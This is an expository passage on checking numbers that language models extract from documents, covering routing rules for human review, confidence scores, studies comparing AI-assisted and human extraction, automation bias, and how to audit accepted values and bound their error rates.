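| Extracted value | Source cell | Field the auditor picks | What code finds | Verdict |
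|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | The number matches and the sum holds | accept |
| 48,120 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | The cell contains 48,210 | reject |
| 44,350 | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2024 | The field differs | reject |
| 18,070 | Gross profit, 2025 | Gross profit, 2025 | The field differs | reject |

In the trial example, the auditor would use the paper's footnote to identify 1.5 as the standard error, and code would confirm that 12.0 / √64 equals 1.5.

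The auditor can still share the extractor's mistake. GPT and Claude made the same mistake about Exxon Mobil's debt, so either might approve the other's answer. Giving the auditor the exact definition of each field, from an XBRL taxonomy or a review's protocol, should reduce this risk. None of the studies above tested the whole design on extracted figures, so its error rates are unknown.

The rules in the code also need testing. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The share in the passages was 10%, 10.9% or 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim. All the Tribunals abstained. In one of them, the auditor also refuted the claim, but a rule in the code forced an abstention because the claim didn't state a period. If the software records which rule caused each abstention, developers can find and correct such rules.

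## Choosing what people review and estimating the remaining errors

Few organisations can afford to have a person read the source of every extracted number. They need a routing rule, which determines which values enter the database directly, which ones the software rejects and which ones go to a person. The check results settle many cases:

| Result of the checks | Route |
|---|---|
| Every check that applies passes | Accept, unless an error in this field would be costly |
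| A check proves the value wrong | Reject and extract again |
| The value passes only on a second attempt | Person |
| Two extractors disagree, or a sum fails | Person |
| The unit or scale is missing | Person |
| "Not found" in a field that most documents contain | Person |

The cost of an error matters as much as its likelihood. Let p be the chance that a value is wrong, C the cost of an uncorrected error, c the cost of one review and r the share of errors that reviewers catch. A review then saves prC on average, so it is worth doing if prC > c, or

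p > c / (rC)

Suppose a review costs $2 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If an uncorrected error costs $500, a review pays off when the chance of an error is above 0.5%. If an uncorrected error costs $20, the chance has to be above 12.5%. A value with a 2% chance of being wrong is therefore worth reviewing only in the first case.

Some proposals for medical research follow this logic. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends that people check the primary outcomes and key effect estimates of the most influential trials, because rechecking everything would use up the time that AI saves. Li and colleagues propose three levels of automation, depending on how complex and risky a type of data is. *GUEST* (2026), a set of preliminary guidelines for literature reviews, instead advises researchers to weight all types of extraction error equally when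 they score a tool. Equal weights make tools simpler to compare, but a team that knows how it will use a number can usually tell which errors would do the most harm.

### Coverage and the error rate among accepted values

Coverage is the share of values that the software accepts without human review. The error rate among accepted values is the share of them that are wrong. Readers need both figures because the software can reach a very low error rate by accepting very few values.

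The following table is invented. It assumes 1,000 extracted values, of which 50 are wrong, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each:

| Lowest score accepted | Values accepted | Wrong values accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept all) | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.50 | 900 | 27 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

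Each increase in the threshold requires more reviews per error found. Raising it from 0 to 0.50 sends 100 values to reviewers, 23 of them wrong, which is about four reviews per error. Going from 0.50 to 0.80 takes ten reviews per error, and going from 0.80 to 0.95 takes 60. If a review costs $2, a missed error costs $50 and reviewers catch every error they review, 0.80 is the best of these thresholds, because going to 0.95 would cost $120 per error found.

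Some published figures can be mistaken for coverage. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 field verifications needed no human intervention. The 76% includes both correct verifications and those with mistakes an evaluator would recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. Someone has to look at a verification to know whether it belongs in the 76%, so software could not have used this classification to decide which ones to skip.

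### Confidence scores from the model itself

The invented score works well because most of the wrong values have low scores. There are several ways to get real scores, and the simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Lin and Yeh do this in meta-pipe, but they use the scores only to decide what people should look at first, because nobody has compared them with actual accuracy.

Another source is the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. The token margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at the point where the model was least certain. Perplexity summarises the whole answer and is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Both measures can miss binding errors, because a model that has picked the wrong column can still assign a high probability to every digit in 44,350.

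*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on reports of heart scans. Llama 3.3 70B used the reports to place the narrowing of each main coronary artery in one of six categories, from 0% to 100%. Its answer matched a radiologist's reading of the same report for 967 of 1,077 arteries (89.8%). Of the 110 errors, 103 were off by a single category.

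The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each score separated errors from correct answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.580 |
| Self-stated confidence | 0.727 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 |
| Features of the case, without any confidence score | 0.805 |
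| Features of the case plus token margin | 0.862 |

The case features (the extracted category, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which artery it was) predicted errors better than any single confidence score, probably because some categories were much harder than others. In a slightly smaller set, Llama was right for 97.0% of arteries with no narrowing but only 70.4% of those narrowed by 25–49%. When building a routing rule, it therefore makes sense to start with past error rates by field and type of case, which are easy to collect, and then test whether a confidence score improves the rule.

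Token margin was the most useful addition to the case features, so the researchers used it to split the arteries into a more certain and a less certain half. The less certain half contained 69 of the errors and the more certain half 41. If a person had reviewed the less certain half, the error rate among the unreviewed values would still have been about 7.6%, compared with 10.2% for all values. A split based on the combined model would presumably have done better.

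These figures come from one hospital and one model. The researchers chose the reports by hand, and a single radiologist read each one, so some "errors" may be differences of opinion between readers. Many commercial models also do not provide token probabilities.

The scores helped little in finding reports that were themselves mistaken. For 1,641 arteries, a later and more reliable examination showed whether the narrowing was severe. Its result disagreed with the extracted value for 29.0% of them. Adding the token margin raised the AUC for predicting these disagreements only from 0.618 to 0.625. A radiologist's reading was also available for 42 of the disagreements, and the model had copied the report correctly in 38 of those.

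### Separately trained confidence estimates

A second model can learn to estimate confidence from examples of right and wrong extractions. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, built such a system at the software company Quantiphi. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters then draws a box around the place on the page where each value came from. A small neural network takes as input the smaller model's internal activations and a comparison between the value and the OCR text in the box. It estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the box is right.

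The network learned from about 75,000 fields in invoices and other business documents. The researchers tested it on more documents from the same collections and on two kinds of form it had not seen. The table shows the results for values, including text as well as numbers:

| | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values correct before any selection | 60.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
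| AUC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| Coverage at a confidence of 0.90 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Accepted values that were correct | 94.5% | 81.9% | 97.7% |

The first row is low partly because a value had to match the reference answer exactly, apart from capitals and spaces, so a correct number in a different format could count as an error.

The confidence estimate is useful on familiar documents but less reliable on others. On shareholder notices, 81.9% of values with a stated confidence of at least 90% were correct, which is hardly better than the accuracy from accepting everything. On the foreign-agent filings, the estimates were too low, so the system accepted only 16% of values although 86.4% were correct. A threshold chosen for one kind of document can therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

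Harikrishnan and colleagues recommend continuing the training on about 120 labelled fields from the new kind of document. This improved the estimates for the boxes, raising the AUC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholder notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the foreign-agent filings. For the values themselves, the AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the filings. Users should therefore set aside some labelled documents to check whether the extra training has helped.

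Value confidence was also less reliable for fields that resemble another field in the same form, such as two dates or two names. The AUC for these fields was 0.050 to 0.133 lower in every test. Revenue for 2025 and revenue for 2024 are similar in this way, so value confidence is likely to be least reliable where binding errors are easiest to make. A routing rule can compensate by sending more of these fields to people.

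### What human verification achieves

The largest comparison of AI-assisted and human extraction took place inside six systematic reviews that were already under way. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, had one team extract data in the traditional way. In the other team, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies:

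| | AI plus verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Reported items that the team extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted items that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. After people checked Claude's work, fewer than 1% of the extracted items were wrong, and many more items were missing than wrong.

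The difference of two percentage points is less certain than the published margins of error imply. Those margins, about 0.6 points either way, are the size expected if the 9,341 items were independent, but errors in the same paper tend to occur together. The models (Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) are also old. The result supports the claim that, at least for this kind of work, AI with a verifier is about as accurate as people alone and faster.

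*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a smaller study, also found that using a model took much less time. People needed 36 minutes per paper, compared with 26.6 seconds for the model plus 13 minutes for a person to review its output. In one of the study's two reviews, the model agreed with the human extractor on 90% of the participants' characteristics but only 77.5% of the statistical results, so reviewers could reasonably spend most of those 13 minutes checking the statistics.

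There is still little evidence on newer models. Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, reports a randomised trial in which its system invented 1.0% of 5,100 data points, which it says matched the rate for experienced reviewers. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is an independent team's plan to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a verifier with human-only extraction on 100 trials in children. An adjudicator who does not know which method produced which answer will settle the differences but will not check items on which both methods agree, so any error the methods share will count as correct.

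### Whether reviewers notice a plausible wrong value

A reviewer checking an extracted number already has an answer in view and may accept it without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found this tendency strongest when people had a lot to attend to. Someone checking hundreds of extracted fields is in a similar position.

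*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

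The effect on checking extracted numbers is probably smaller. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, while a reviewer can check an extracted 48,120 by comparing it with the printed 48,210. Some checks are closer to the radiologists' task, such as deciding whether 20.2% or 19.5% is the event rate that a review needs. The low rate of false values in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues also suggests that verifiers can work carefully, though it does not show how many false values they had to catch.

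Researchers disagree about how extraction systems should account for this bias. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on maintenance flowcharts, argues that systems should leave out doubtful items, because people find it easier to fill a gap than to spot an error in a plausible result. But missed items were the most common remaining error in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, so reviewers don't reliably fill gaps either. A form that makes reviewers search the document for the value of every empty field might help.

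*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reversed the usual order to keep the model's answers from biasing people during extraction. People extracted all the comparisons from the papers, GPT-4 checked them, and a person settled every disagreement. This gives up most of the time a model could save, but it makes sense for a few fields where errors matter most.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their queue and removing them afterwards. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, r in the cost formula is about 0.8. The planted errors should include values from the wrong column or time point as well as mistyped digits, which are much easier to check.

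### What official guidance asks of people

Cochrane's usual standard for outcome data is still two people working independently. In a November 2025 position statement, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, its Rapid Reviews Methods Group describes semi-automation as software that assists reviewers without replacing them, and notes that language models' performance has varied greatly between studies. The group also accepts that teams doing rapid reviews, which already trade some rigour for speed, may adopt such tools sooner than others.

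*GUEST*, a proposal by researchers and not an official standard, goes further and allows a model to replace one of the two human extractors. It calls for the model to give a quote or page reference for every value so that a person can trace and verify it.

Software companies sometimes overstate the rules. Under PRISMA 2020, authors need only describe how they collected and confirmed the data, but Elicit tells customers that the guideline requires verifying every extracted value.

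### Auditing the accepted values

Reviewing flagged values does not show how many errors remain among the others. Gun, for example, could estimate that about 5% of unanimous "no limit" answers were wrong only by having reports read that nothing had flagged. An audit of the finished data can follow these steps:

1. List all values that the software accepted in a given period, including every "not found".
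2. Draw a random sample from the list, with as few values as possible from the same document. Draw a separate sample from the flagged values that people have already reviewed.
3. Give the auditor the document and the definition of the field, but hide the extracted value.
4. Have code compare the auditor's value with the extracted one.
5. Ask a third person to settle each difference without knowing which value came from the system.

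Hiding the value in step 3 matters because an auditor who sees it can fall for the same plausible error as the first reviewer.

If the audit finds no errors, simple algebra gives an upper limit for the error rate. With a true error rate of p, the chance of drawing n correct values in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

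The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is therefore probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without an error. At a rate of 0.1%, about 95 of 100 fifty-field records would be free of errors. If the audit finds one error, the bound is about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, the bound is about 6.3/n. These bounds assume independent draws, so 300 values from six documents support a much weaker conclusion than 300 values from 300 documents.

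A small audit can find no errors even when several percent of the records are wrong. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), people checked 49 records that both a model judge and a rule-based checker had accepted, and all 49 were correct. Even if those 49 were a random sample, up to 6% of the records accepted by both could still be wrong.

An estimate of the overall error rate should weight the rates for accepted and reviewed values by each group's share of the database. Suppose software accepted 9,000 values and people reviewed 1,000. An audit of 300 values from each group finds no errors among the accepted values and 12 (4%) among the reviewed ones. The estimated error rate for the whole database is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%. Pooling the samples without weights would give 12/600, or 2%, which is too high because reviewed values make up half the audit but only a tenth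 of the database.

### Separate results for each field

A low average error rate can hide a field that is mostly wrong. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used a language model to draft a catalogue of research papers. In a check of 372 entries from 31 records, 19 entries (5.1%) were wrong. All 19 were in the same field, where the software had filled in "mixed" by default, so that field was wrong in 61% of the records.

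Fixing a single default removed every error the audit had found, which no one could have predicted from the average error rate. The audit found no errors in the 341 entries it checked from the other fields, so the upper bound on their combined error rate is 0.9%. But it checked only about 31 entries per field, and any one field could still have an error rate of almost 10%.

A stratified sample avoids this problem by drawing a set number of values from each important field and type of document. Document type can matter as much as the field. In *NumTrace*, Claude's binding errors were about ten times as common on Form 13F as in financial statements. Few teams can check 300 values for every combination of field and document type, but they can concentrate on fields where an error would have serious consequences and on fields that closely resemble others in the same form.

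*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned audit for a prostate cancer study in which a model will extract values such as PSA level and prostate volume from hospital records. Two clinically trained people will independently read the records of at least 200 patients, and the team will score each field separately. A third reviewer, who will not see any of the earlier answers, will read a smaller set of records on which the two readers and the model do not all agree. The team will then classify each discrepancy as an extraction error, an annotator's error or an ambiguity in the source. Only extraction errors call for a change to the prompt.

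The plan would be too lenient for important numbers in two ways. First, it flags a field only if its F1 score is below 0.80, so a field with nearly a fifth of its values wrong could pass. Second, some of the study's variables are missing for up to 78% of cases. If an extracted field were that sparse, 200 patients would supply only about 44 values, and even if all of them were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 7%. The auditors would have to keep drawing patients until they had enough records with a value for that field.
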